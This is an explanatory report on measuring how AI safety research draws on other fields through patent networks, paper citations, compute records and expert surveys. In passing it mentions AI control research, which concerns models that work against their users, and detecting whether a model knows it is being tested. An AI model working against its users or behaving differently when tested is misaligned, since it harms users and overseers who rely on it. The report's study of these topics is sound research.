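*Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) built its network from 1.8 million US patents. Most citations went to patents in the same field. The paper reports results with and without these same-field citations, because a field's patenting can stay high for reasons unrelated to its earlier inventions, such as rising government funding. In a hypothetical example without them, chip testing would have a weight of 0.75 on semiconductors and 0.25 on optics. The real network changed slowly, with a correlation of more than 0.9 between its weights in one decade and the next.

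### Predicting a field's patents from its neighbours

Acemoglu and his co-authors measured the network in 1975–1994 and used it to predict how much each field would patent in 1995–2004. They also measured how long citations take to arrive. For example, if chip-testing patents tend to cite seven-year-old optics patents, a burst of optics patents in 1990 raises the predicted number of chip-testing patents in 1997.

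Across 36 broad fields, these predictions explained 55% of the variation in patenting, much of it because large fields tend to stay large. When Acemoglu and colleagues looked only at how each field departed from its own long-run level, the figure fell to 14%. In that stricter test, a field with 10% more predicted patents had about 8.5% more actual ones. Among 353 narrower classes, the increase was only 3% to 4%. AI safety would be a narrow class, so if either result applies to it, the smaller one is the better guide.

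A boom across many fields could produce the same pattern. But it should lift both the fields that cite chip testing and the fields that chip testing cites, so growth in either group should predict chip testing's patents equally well. Acemoglu and colleagues found that most of the predictive power came from growth in the cited fields, which makes a shared boom less likely to be the whole explanation but doesn't rule one out. The results held when they dropped any single field, but not when they dropped all the computer and communication fields. Links between fields may be strongest in computing, which would make the results more relevant to AI safety, or the computing boom of the 1990s may account for much of the effect.

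Pichler and colleagues tried to predict growth in patenting, which is harder than predicting its level. They used 9.8 million US patents from 1836 to 2017, with about 91 million citations and roughly 650 patent classes. Classes that cited fast-growing classes tended to grow fast themselves. When the researchers randomly changed which classes cited which, this correlation fell to around zero.

They then fitted a network model to the data up to 2002 and forecast each class's patents for 2003 to 2017. For comparison, they used a standard model based only on a class's own past. The network model's percentage error was lower by an average of 28 percentage points when they gave it the neighbours' actual future growth, and by 20 points when they didn't. For example, if the standard model's error were 70%, a 28-point reduction would bring it to 42%.

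Only the 20% gain comes from a real forecast, since nobody in 2002 knew how fast the neighbouring classes would grow. In that forecast, the network model did better on average for 63% of classes but significantly worse for 18%, so a funder interested in one field couldn't assume that the network would improve predictions for it.

### How growth spreads from field to field

The model behind these forecasts extends the Cobb-Douglas function to many fields:

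new knowledge in field i = θᵢ × Rᵢ^α × K₁^(βWᵢ₁) × K₂^(βWᵢ₂) × …

Here R is a field's research effort, K₁, K₂, … are the stocks of knowledge in each field, and θ is the field's productivity. The elasticity with respect to research effort is α, and the elasticity with respect to all existing knowledge is β. The citation weights W divide β among the fields. If β is 0.5 and safety research has a weight of 0.5 on chips, doubling the stock of chip knowledge makes safety researchers produce new knowledge 19% faster, because 2^0.25 is 1.19.

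If research effort in each field grows at a constant rate λ, knowledge in each field eventually grows at a constant rate g as well. Pichler and colleagues call this the steady state:

gᵢ = [αλᵢ + β × (sum of Wᵢⱼ × gⱼ over all other fields j)] ÷ (1 − βWᵢᵢ)

The numerator adds the growth from the field's own effort to the growth from neighbouring fields. The formula divides this sum because new knowledge also helps the field that produced it.

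The following example adapts a two-technology case from Pichler and colleagues, and all its numbers are invented. In it, α and β are both 0.5. Safety research draws half its knowledge from chips and half from itself, while chip research draws only on itself. Research effort grows 2% a year in safety and 5% in chips.

- Chip knowledge grows at (0.5 × 5%) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 5% a year.
- Safety knowledge grows at (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.5 × 5%) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 3.0% a year.

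Safety research would grow at 2% if it drew on no other field. If growth in chip research effort doubled to 10%, safety research would grow at 4.7% without anyone spending more on it.

Capability research might draw more heavily on chips, so the table adds a capability field whose effort also grows 2% a year but which gets 70% of its knowledge from chips.

| Growth in chip research effort | Safety knowledge | Capability knowledge | Gap |
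|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.2 points |
| 10% a year | 4.7% | 5.3% | 0.6 points |

Faster chip research has a positive gross effect on safety but a negative net effect, because capability research gains more. We would need separate citation weights for safety and capability research to find out whether this happens in reality.

The answer also depends heavily on β. Pichler and colleagues estimated it at 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 for growth over ten, far above the 0.5 in the example. With a β of 0.9 and an α of 0.1, chips would still grow at 5% a year and safety would grow at 4.5%. Doubling the growth in chip effort would raise safety's growth to 8.5%. But growth that all fields share may inflate the estimates of β. The formula also describes a steady state, and a field whose main input has been growing fivefold a year is probably not in one.

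Some of the fitted model's results are hard to take literally. For five patent classes, including multipurpose hand tools, the model implies that extra research in another class would help more than extra research in the class itself. All five rely heavily on the class for medical diagnosis and surgery. Surgical research may improve hand tools that much, but the result may also arise because many surgical instruments are hand tools.

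### Estimating how fast a technology improves

More patents don't necessarily mean better technology. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) estimates how quickly technologies improve, such as how much faster chips become each year, from the position of patents in the citation network.

They started with 30 technologies whose performance researchers had measured over long periods. They calculated each patent's centrality, which is how often the patent lies on a path of citations connecting two other patents. Because older patents and those in busy fields have more chances to lie on such paths, they compared each patent's score with its scores in randomly rearranged citation networks, which gave a number between 0 and 1. Earlier work had found a correlation of 0.8 between a very similar measure and the logarithm of a technology's improvement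 rate.

If X is the average centrality of a technology's patents, the estimated improvement rate, before a statistical correction, is

e^(6.217X − 4.974)

An average centrality of 0.5 gives 15.5% a year, and 0.6 gives 28.8%.

Singh and his co-authors applied the formula to 1,757 technologies, which cover 97% of the US patents they considered from 1976 to mid-2015. The average technology improved by about 19% a year, oil and gas drilling by 6.5%, and semiconductor devices by 42.6%. The semiconductor figure is not far from Epoch AI's 49% a year for AI chips, although Epoch measured performance per dollar and covered a later period.

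Software had the highest estimated rates, at 193% a year for data encryption and 229% for managing computer networks. Faster progress in encryption could matter for AI safety, since remote attestation relies on it. But the software estimates are the least certain. Singh and colleagues note that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over long periods, so there is little data to check the formula against.

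They also found that the number of patents in a technology explained only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. A surge in AI patents is therefore weak evidence that AI is improving faster, and having few safety patents would be weak evidence that safety research is slow.

A funder could use these rates to guess which inputs to safety research will improve fastest, but the rates don't show how much those improvements would help safety research. Estimating a rate for safety research itself would require a set of safety patents and some measure of performance to test the estimate against. Interpretability has no measure that researchers have tracked for decades, as they have operations per second for chips.

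### Comparing the wording of patents

Two inventions can be closely related even if neither patent cites the other. In *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2025) looked for such links in the abstracts of 6.5 million US patents from 1976 to 2021. They gave more weight to words that were common in one sector's abstracts but rare in most other sectors', and treated two sectors as close if they shared many heavily weighted words. In one of their examples, two abstracts about predicting machine failures both mention "machine learning" and "maintenance", so they score as similar to each other but not to an abstract about glue.

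Across 128 sectors, a burst of invention in similar sectors raised a sector's own patenting within about five years, but the effect then faded. Becoming better connected to the rest of the network also raised a sector's patenting, but this effect took more than five years to appear and lasted longer. If the same is true of AI safety, some benefits of building links with other fields would come too late to help with dangerous AI systems that arrive within a few years.

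Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues found larger effects when they measured technical links by patents' wording than by citations. They suggest that wording captures a broader set of links, including those from small improvements, while citations mostly follow the leading inventions. Comparing wording could also help trace links to AI safety, because it might pick up a borrowed method such as sparse coding when the borrower doesn't cite the source. But similar wording doesn't show which field borrowed from the other. Safety and capability patents would also look alike, since both describe language models, training and activations.

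### Where AI safety appears in patents

None of the roughly 650 classes in Pichler and colleagues' network is for AI safety. Newer models can be even coarser. In *Modeling Innovation Ecosystem Dynamics through Interacting Reinforced Bernoulli Processes*, Aletti, Crimaldi and colleagues sorted US patents from 1980 to 2018 by only the first letter of their classification code. They counted a patent as a success in a category if later patents in that category cited it often enough, and estimated how much success in one category raised the chance of success in others. Their estimate of 0.643 implies substantial interaction between categories, but the categories are too broad to separate safety research from the rest of computing.

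A researcher could instead pick out safety patents one by one, but would have to decide what counts as safety. Software that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions could be a safety method or an ordinary product feature. Even for AI as a whole, the four methods that Hötte and colleagues compared rarely selected the same patents.

Recent counts sort patents by kind of AI, so they don't show how many concern safety, though some may. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reported that 107,279 AI patents were granted worldwide in 2025, up 83% in three years, and that 15% of them were about agents. According to Loeb & Loeb's *An Explosion of GenAI Patent Filings* (2026), applicants filed patents covering more than 56,000 new generative-AI inventions in 2024 and 2025, more than in the previous ten years combined.

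The closest evidence comes from responsible AI, a neighbouring field. In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) identified 1,747 papers in that field from 2015 to 2022 and checked which had citations in US patents and which had a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

| Topic | Papers | Cited in a US patent | Linked to a code repository |
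|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 4.8% | 47.4% |
| Privacy | 538 | 7.4% | 52.6% |
| Accountability | 318 | 2.8% | 41.5% |
| Explainability | 219 | 5.5% | 55.3% |
| Sustainability | 115 | 7.8% | 52.2% |

In total, patents cited 97 of the papers, or 5.6%. Even that share may be too high for the field as a whole, because Septiandri and his co-authors left out papers with fewer academic citations than years since publication. The repository figures are probably too high as well, because part of the sample came from a website that lists papers with public code.

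Septiandri and colleagues put the average wait for a first patent citation at more than eight years, compared with one year for a repository. They used survival analysis, which includes each paper for as long as there are data on it. A paper from 2021, for example, helps estimate the chance of a citation in the first year but not in the fifth. The oldest papers were from 2015 and the patent data ended in 2022, so the researchers could not have followed any paper for much more than eight years. The result probably means that at least half of the papers would still have no patent citation after eight years, and many may never get one.

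Results for AI safety could be quite different from those for responsible AI. Septiandri and colleagues chose papers whose abstracts closely matched keywords drawn mainly from a US government framework for managing AI risk. They dropped "robustness" as a keyword because AI researchers use it too broadly, yet robustness is a large part of safety research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists 131 entries for adversarial training, which prepares a model for inputs designed to fool it, and 217 for helping models cope with situations unlike their training, in its tally of safety methods. The responsible-AI papers also include work on AI's energy use, which most definitions of AI safety leave out. Explainability overlaps with interpretability, but the sample ends before most of the interpretability research on today's language models was published.

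The study also measures a flow in the opposite direction, from research to invention. A patent that cites a fairness paper shows that an inventor may have used fairness research, but to measure what safety research depends on, we would need to know what safety researchers used. Still, if AI safety resembles responsible AI, a patent network would miss more than nine-tenths of AI safety papers, so the study is a useful warning about coverage.

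### What a patent citation records

An inventor may cite a patent after learning from it, but patent examiners also add citations, for instance to show that part of a claimed invention already existed. In such cases, the inventor may never have seen the older patent. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues note that examination outcomes can vary considerably between examiners, even in the same patent office.

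Applicants also have strategic reasons to cite or not to cite earlier inventions. They may omit them, or disclose them only where patents help to protect profits or block competitors. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues give computers and electronics as an example of blocking, so this is a problem for anyone using patents to study AI.

Dividing by a class's total citations doesn't correct for selective omissions. Suppose a set of safety patents should contain 1,000 citations, with 200 to chips and 800 to software. If applicants leave out half the software citations, the weight on chips rises from 20% to 33%, even though the inventors learned no more from chip research.

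Surveys offer a check on whether patent citations reflect real learning. *Dynamic patterns of knowledge flows across technological domains* (Kim and Magee, 2017) describes work from 2000 in which Jaffe and colleagues analysed surveys of R&D managers. They concluded that patent citations contain a fair amount of noise but give a reasonably good indication of a "learning trail". This supports using citations to study large fields, where random errors tend to cancel out. If a fifth of a field's citations go to chips, a sample of 10,000 citations estimates that share with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. With 50 citations, which may be more realistic for a narrow area of AI safety, the standard error is almost 6 points. Larger samples don't correct systematic errors, such as selective omissions. The surveys also predate modern AI, and companies may cite differently now.

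All the networks described here use US patents. Singh and colleagues argue that these represent invention worldwide because most global companies want protection in such a large market, but that seems doubtful for recent AI. According to Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026), only about 9% of generative-AI filings in 2025 were for inventions filed in more than one jurisdiction, partly because Chinese applicants mostly file at home. A US network would therefore miss much of the Chinese work.

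Patent data also lag behind invention. Patent offices can take up to 18 months to publish an application, and Septiandri and colleagues give 24 to 30 months as the usual time from filing to grant. A network of patents granted in late 2026 would mostly cover inventions from 2024 or earlier. That delay matters little for oil drilling, but in AI safety the data could miss a generation of models and the methods researchers developed to study them.

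### Dependence that leaves no citation

Suppose the three university researchers patented their method for detecting whether a model knows it is being tested. They might cite earlier inventions for monitoring software, but they would have no reason to cite Nvidia's patents on the processors they rented. They needed the chips to run the experiment but borrowed no ideas from them. Their work would therefore have a weight of about zero on chips in a citation network, and in Pichler and colleagues' formula, faster chip research would not directly help them.

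Economists call knowledge "embodied" when it reaches users inside a product they buy. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues explain that citations capture only disembodied knowledge, while embodied knowledge spreads through equipment purchases and workers who change jobs. Patents therefore largely miss the effects of cheaper processors, easier cloud rental and better access to models.

Researchers can use records of what industries buy from one another to capture some of the progress that spreads through purchased goods and services. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hötte that combined such records with patent citations for US industries. The citation links appeared to matter more, which supports using patents. But US industries hold many patents, whereas a safety team might rent thousands of processor-hours without ever filing one. Records of those processor-hours would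 be much more informative than patents about safety teams' dependence on chips.

Patents also miss knowledge that is never patented, such as mathematical theorems, which patent law generally doesn't protect. Septiandri and colleagues cite work by Ahmadpoor and Jones, who linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research papers and found that mathematics was the field furthest from patents, while computer science was among the closest. A patent network would therefore tend to understate how much safety research depends on mathematics relative to engineering. AI companies may also keep a useful training method secret instead of patenting it, which leaves no patent for later work to cite.

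Patent networks also give forecasters little evidence when two fields connect for the first time. Kim and Magee studied citations among 29 technologies from 1976 to 2013 and found that knowledge flows grew mostly between technologies that already had links, which makes the networks fairly predictable where links exist. Before 2018, a patent network would have given complexity theory almost no weight in research on supervising AI, even if both fields had filed patents.

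## What citations between research papers show and miss

Safety researchers publish far more papers than patents, so their papers' reference lists are a better record of the ideas they take from other fields than patent citations are. But the results of citation analysis depend heavily on which papers count as safety research, and reference lists leave out most of the equipment researchers use.

### From reference lists to shares

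The usual method has four steps:

1. Decide which papers count as safety research.
2. Collect the papers and their reference lists.
3. Assign each cited work to a field.
4. Divide the number of references to each field by the total, and repeat for other years.

*We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The study covered about 77,000 papers from the field's main archive, with 3.1 million citations, and used labels from a program that sorts papers into 23 fields by title and abstract. Computer science's share of the citations rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% by 2020, and linguistics lost much of its earlier influence.

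Suppose we do the same for two sets of safety papers, one from 2020 and one from 2025, each with 100 references. These numbers are invented.

| Field of the cited work | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (other than safety) | 58 | 50 |
| AI safety | 12 | 28 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 14 | 8 |
| Psychology and philosophy | 8 | 4 |
| Computer security | 6 | 9 |
| Chips and cloud computing | 2 | 1 |

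Excluding references to safety papers, machine learning's share of references rose from 66% in 2020 (58 of 88) to 69% in 2025 (50 of 72). Its share of all references fell from 58% to 50%, but this doesn't show that safety research became less dependent on machine learning, because the 2025 papers had much more earlier safety work to cite.

A safety paper can also use an idea from another field but cite only an earlier safety paper that used it. The first interpretability researchers to use sparse coding on language models might cite the vision researchers who developed it. Later researchers may cite only the interpretability paper, although they rely on sparse coding just as much.

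Wahle and colleagues also combine the shares into a diversity index:

index = 1 − (sum of the squared shares)

This index is the chance that two references picked at random go to different fields. In language processing, it fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. In the invented example, it rises from 0.62 to 0.66 because references are spread more evenly between safety and machine learning, even though the safety papers come to cite their own field more than twice as often. A rising index therefore doesn't prove that a field is learning more from others.

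Large fields get many references because they offer more to cite, so a field's share of citations needs to be compared with a baseline. Wahle and colleagues take the share of citations that one field gives to another and subtract the average share that all 23 fields give to the cited field. Psychology was the third most cited field outside computer science in language processing papers, but its share was 5 percentage points below that average. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* compares the observed number of citations with the number expected by chance. Computer vision papers cited machine learning 1.1 times as often as expected and other computer vision papers 5.3 times as often.

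Mistakes in the third step matter most for small shares. The program that sorted papers into 23 fields was right 86% of the time. The one that sorted computer science papers into subfields did worse, scoring 74% on a measure that penalises both wrong labels and missed papers. If such a program mistook two of the 58 machine-learning references for chip research, perhaps because they were about running models efficiently, the share for chips and cloud computing would double from 2% to 4%.

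Some published results look like labelling mistakes. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* attributes over 40% of the knowledge flowing into computer vision to engineering fields such as signal processing, computational mechanics and aerospace engineering. Signal processing is a plausible source, but the other two are surprising enough to cast doubt on the field labels.

### Which papers count as safety research

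AI safety has no journal or database category that everyone accepts, so anyone who counts safety papers has to choose a definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), chose a deliberately broad one. ETO counts research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real conditions "with minimal adverse side effects", including work on alignment, robustness, explainability, bias and fairness. It usually excludes research agendas and most work on privacy.

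CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those whose positive labels were correct at least 74% of the time. It used these rules to label many more articles and trained a classifier on the result. Publication year was one of the classifier's inputs. If the classifier learned to treat recent articles as more likely to be about safety, it would exaggerate the field's growth.

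ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers published about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, again about 2%.

The newest data cover 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with US authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles, so safety's share would be around 3%. Some of the increase from 2% may come from changes to the database. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions better data on authors' affiliations and a new classification of research fields.

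A 2026 classification of 55,794 papers at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) used a narrower definition of AI safety. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract, with separate categories for fairness, explainability and truthfulness. It classified 4.2% of the papers as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS.

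The narrower definition gives the higher share mainly because the conference data include 2025 and 2026, when safety papers were most common. From 2019 to 2024, 585 of 31,566 conference papers were about safety, or 1.9%, which is less than ETO's 3%. The two shares are also based on different kinds of research. ETO's total for AI includes nearly 200,000 articles on medical uses, while the conferences mostly publish research on machine-learning methods.

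Two other counts show how much these choices can change the result. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check the matches. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered only generative AI papers from five companies and six US universities.

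| Count | Papers searched | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2019–2024 | About 1.85 million AI articles in English | Broad, with fairness and explainability | About 3% |
| Conference classification, 2019–2026 | 55,794 papers at three conferences | Narrower, without fairness and explainability | 4.2% |
| Roytburg and Miller, 2020–2025 | 102,329 papers at twelve conferences | Safety keywords, with ethics counted separately | 2.8%, or 3.4% with papers that mix the two |
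| Strauss and colleagues, 2020–March 2025 | 9,439 papers on generative AI | Safety and reliability, including products already in use | 12.5% |

Despite these differences, counts that track the field over time show it growing. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, had already found a significant increase in research since 2015, though more papers do not necessarily mean more progress.

How safety research is defined also affects how much it seems to depend on other fields. Suppose 10% of the references in alignment papers are to computer security research, compared with 40% in papers on adversarial robustness. If each group supplies half of all references, security's share is 25%. That share falls to 10% if the definition leaves out adversarial robustness.

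A field's share of citations can also change over time under a single definition of safety research, because the mix of topics changes. In the conference classification, adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety research from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. If robustness papers cite more security research than interpretability papers do, this shift would lower security's share even if robustness researchers relied on it as much as before. Comparing shares within each area would avoid this problem.

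### Flows that researchers have measured

No one appears to have published a study of how often AI safety papers cite research on chips or cloud computing. The chip part would be fairly easy to do, because CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes classifiers for both AI safety and chip design and fabrication. A researcher could use them to find both groups of papers and count the references from the safety papers to the chip papers. Cloud computing would probably need its own classifier.

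The closest measurement concerns AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers, using a language model to judge how each paper dealt with the other field. About 60% of the safety papers did not refer to AI ethics. Of those that did, about 87% mentioned it only superficially, and 0.9% rejected its framing of the issues. Ethics papers that referred to safety rejected its framing more often, in 5.5% of cases.

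A simple citation count would treat all of these references as signs of influence. The problem may be smaller for other fields, since a researcher who cites a theorem has often used it. But the result is a good reason to read a sample of references before interpreting a share of citations.

The language model's judgements are also uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only modestly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement was 0.48 on how directly papers engaged with the other field and 0.38 on how far they combined the two. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own answers, so the higher scores aren't an independent check.

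Citations from machine learning as a whole give some idea of where safety researchers' methods come from. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons*, 30% of machine learning's citations went to statistical fields, which cited machine learning much less in return. About 20% went to engineering fields such as control and electrical engineering. Electrical engineering covers much more than chips, so the 20% figure doesn't show how much machine learning draws on chip research. Safety research probably draws on statistics too, but its theoretical work and studies of human judges may have quite different sources.

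Other studies don't use citations as data. *AI Safety for Everyone* mapped terms that appear together in titles and abstracts, and found a group of papers centred on cybersecurity. Like similar wording in patents, such a map doesn't show which field learned from the other.

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship instead of citations because they considered citations a noisy sign of what researchers had learned. In their network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. If links to other fields are similarly concentrated, a few people might be the source of much of what safety researchers learn from those fields. Co-authorship would show when a complexity theorist joins a project on debate, but it would miss the influence of sparse coding if safety researchers learned it from papers and never worked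 with its inventors.

### What reference lists leave out

Like patents, reference lists omit most of what researchers buy or rent, such as processors and cloud services. Models and software are a partial exception, because their developers often publish a paper for users to cite. Their citation counts therefore depend on developers' publishing habits. If one developer releases a model with a technical report and another releases a similar model with only a web page, the first model will appear more important to safety research even when both have the same number of users.

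Much safety work is also missing from the databases. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex, a large open research database, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected them from the company's website. *Bridging the Gap* added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers because the latest safety work often appears as preprints or blog posts before journals or conferences publish it. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, partly because preprints haven't passed peer review and partly to avoid counting the same work twice.

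These choices can remove most of a research area. Only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference classification were about AI control, which aims to prevent harm even if a model is working against its users. The number is probably low both because there are few control researchers and because they often publish elsewhere. Adding blog posts wouldn't fully solve the problem, since many posts link to their sources instead of listing references, and someone would have to collect and classify the links.

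Internal documents are harder still. Strauss and colleagues report that AI companies increasingly keep research findings to themselves.

A reference list also gives every source the same weight. In the invented example, one of the two references to chips and cloud computing could be the source of the paper's whole method, while most of the 58 to machine learning are background. The cited work may not be the original source either. Irving and colleagues, for example, cited a textbook for complexity theory.

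New work needs time to collect citations. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* found that, for the most cited fifth of papers from leading AI conferences, the average time to reach 100 citations fell from about 1,100 days to 800 between 2010 and 2019, but 800 days is still more than two years. Even if a chip-security result from early 2026 proved essential for checking on AI developers, it would barely appear in that year's safety papers. A funder can therefore learn more from reference shares about which outside advances mattered a few years ago than about which ones matter now.

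### Acknowledgements, processor-hours and model names

Researchers often disclose more about what they used in the rest of a paper than in its reference list. They may thank an organisation for computing time, report how many processors they needed, or name the models they tested.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 about foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks. Only 16.5% of the papers gave the number of graphics processors used, and 24.2% gave the type. These figures cover AI research in general, not safety research.

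The true rate is probably higher, because a language model extracted the figures and missed some. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 researchers about 312 papers, and the researchers gave the number of processors for 288 of them. People reading the papers found this number in 172, and the language model found it in only 116. For processor-hours, the language model missed 88.6% of what the researchers could report. A newer model would probably miss less, but it couldn't recover figures that the papers left out.

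Published figures can also be too low. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues compared the number of processors listed in the paper with the number its first author gave in the survey. The author had used more processors than the paper listed in 46.4% of cases and fewer in 15.0%. Some authors explained that they had run experiments they left out of the paper. If a safety team searches 80 layers of a model and publishes a result from one, the computing used to search the other 79 also counts toward the discovery.

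Processor-hours are much more useful than the number of processors. Four processors running for a day supply 96 processor-hours, while the same four running for six months supply about 17,500. Conferences that require authors to report their computing get more complete figures, so a new reporting rule could look like a sudden increase in processor use.

Acknowledgements could show who supplied free computing. Searching them for thanks to the Center for AI Safety's cluster or the UK's AIRR would give a minimum count of the papers that used either one. But only 15.3% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' study named the agency and country that funded them. In the conference classification, about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, but such links often involve salaries or grants rather than computing. Company researchers rarely need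 to thank their employer for computing, so acknowledgements would make safety research look more dependent on charities and governments than it is.

Model names are better evidence of the effect of access. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most widely used. If researchers recorded activations from Llama for an interpretability paper, they clearly benefited from Meta's decision to publish the weights. A citation to the Llama report is weaker evidence, because researchers may cite it only as background. Automated searches for model names have the same problem, so they need to separate the models that researchers ran from those they only discussed.

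The best records of computing use probably come from the clusters, where job-scheduling software can record how long each job ran, including jobs for failed experiments and projects that never led to a paper. The Center for AI Safety or AIRR could link these records to the resulting papers and publish the processor-hours each paper used. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose for AI companies could do the same for internal research.

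Even perfect logs would record how much computing a team used, not how much it needed. A team that used 5,000 free processor-hours might have reached the same result with 500 if it had been paying for them. Finding out would require asking the researchers what they would have done with less, or running a trial like the one Cunningham and colleagues propose.

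## How experts are asked about dependence, and how their answers go wrong

The people who ran a project may have a good idea of how it would have gone with half the compute, and surveys are one way to collect that knowledge. Surveys can ask researchers to rate the inputs to their work, to imagine having had less of one input, or to estimate the probability of one advance if another comes first. Nearly all the published answers concern AI research in general, and the most detailed are several years old.

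### Rating the inputs

In June 2022, CSET surveyed AI researchers in the United States about what their work depended on. *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023) summarises the results, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes them more fully. CSET drew up a list of 27,172 authors from leading journals and conferences and 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, together less than 2% of the list. Two-thirds of the complete responses came from academics.

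| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to your most significant project? | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First spending priority if your budget doubled? | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |

The first row is weak evidence about dependence, because an input can be essential even when more of it would be useless. A theorist might rate mathematical skill as extremely important and still gain nothing from a second mathematician. The second row is more useful to a funder because it concerns extra resources, but it shows only what people would buy first, not how much more research they would get. For example, a university group with free computing would sensibly spend new money on staff.

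Respondents rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. About 43% had never rejected a project because of compute in the previous two years, though 76% had revised one for that reason at least sometimes. One respondent said they chose projects "where I'm not blocked by these things". Researchers who choose projects this way would report no shortage of compute even if limited compute had determined their whole research agenda.

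CSET concluded from a 2022 survey that compute is not an all-purpose way to promote AI progress. That was a reasonable reading of the answers, but they were given before ChatGPT appeared and before the chip shortage of 2026, so the conclusion may not describe AI research now. CSET also did not report results for safety researchers separately.

### Imagining a decade with less

In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked machine-learning researchers to imagine a different past. Each person answered three of the five questions, chosen at random, so each question got only 59 to 71 answers.

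| What respondents imagined about the past decade | Median estimate of lost progress in AI capabilities |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% |
| Hardware costs falling by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training datasets | 40% |
| Half as much funding | 40% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |

The two questions describe changes of different sizes, so the larger loss of progress for hardware doesn't by itself show that hardware matters more than researchers. One question halves the number of researchers, while the other makes hardware four times as expensive at the end of the decade as it really was. With a Cobb-Douglas function, losing 30% of progress when researchers halve implies an elasticity of about 0.5. Losing 50% would imply the same elasticity if hardware had cost four times as much throughout the decade. But the price difference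 would have grown gradually, so a factor of two is a better average, which implies an elasticity of 1. Depending on the conversion, respondents thought hardware was either about as important as researchers or twice as important.

The examples in the questions may also have influenced the answers. AI Impacts told respondents to write "20" if they expected 20% less progress, and the hardware question also explained how someone might arrive at 75%.

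AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that cheaper computing again ranked as the most important input. Algorithms, which had tied for first in 2016, now tied for last with researcher effort. Opinion may have changed as companies trained ever larger models, or the small 2016 sample may have been misleading. Grace and colleagues also found far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. An answer of 100% means that AI would have made no progress with, say, half the funding. Few people can have believed that, so some respondents probably misunderstood the question.

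If a survey asks about only one input, its results can't be used to compare that input with others. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked experts how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited compute. According to Gelles and colleagues, most expected an increase of at least 50%, but the survey had no similar question about data or talent.

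### What safety researchers have told surveys

More recent surveys cover safety research but ask mainly about priorities. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked experts to rate research areas in AI reliability and security for importance and tractability, and multiplied the two ratings to get a score of up to 25. The experts rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. One was confidential computing, the technology behind remote attestation. Chipmakers' control over the hardware could explain that rating, but so could a need for more money or time. The survey could have separated these explanations by asking experts to rate the tractability of each area again, assuming chipmakers had already built the necessary hardware.

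The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* includes the view that AI safety is limited by talent rather than funding. This resembles CSET's result, but funding can pay for processors as well as staff, so the view doesn't show whether talent or compute is the greater constraint. Leaders may also notice hiring problems more than their researchers do.

No one appears to have published a survey of safety researchers on how much their work would speed up if compute became cheaper or a neighbouring field advanced. Such a survey would be easy to start, because CSET published its questionnaire and analysis code in *Compute Survey 2022*. CSET couldn't release the individual answers because of research-ethics rules, so outsiders can't look for safety researchers among the original respondents.

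### Forecasts with a condition

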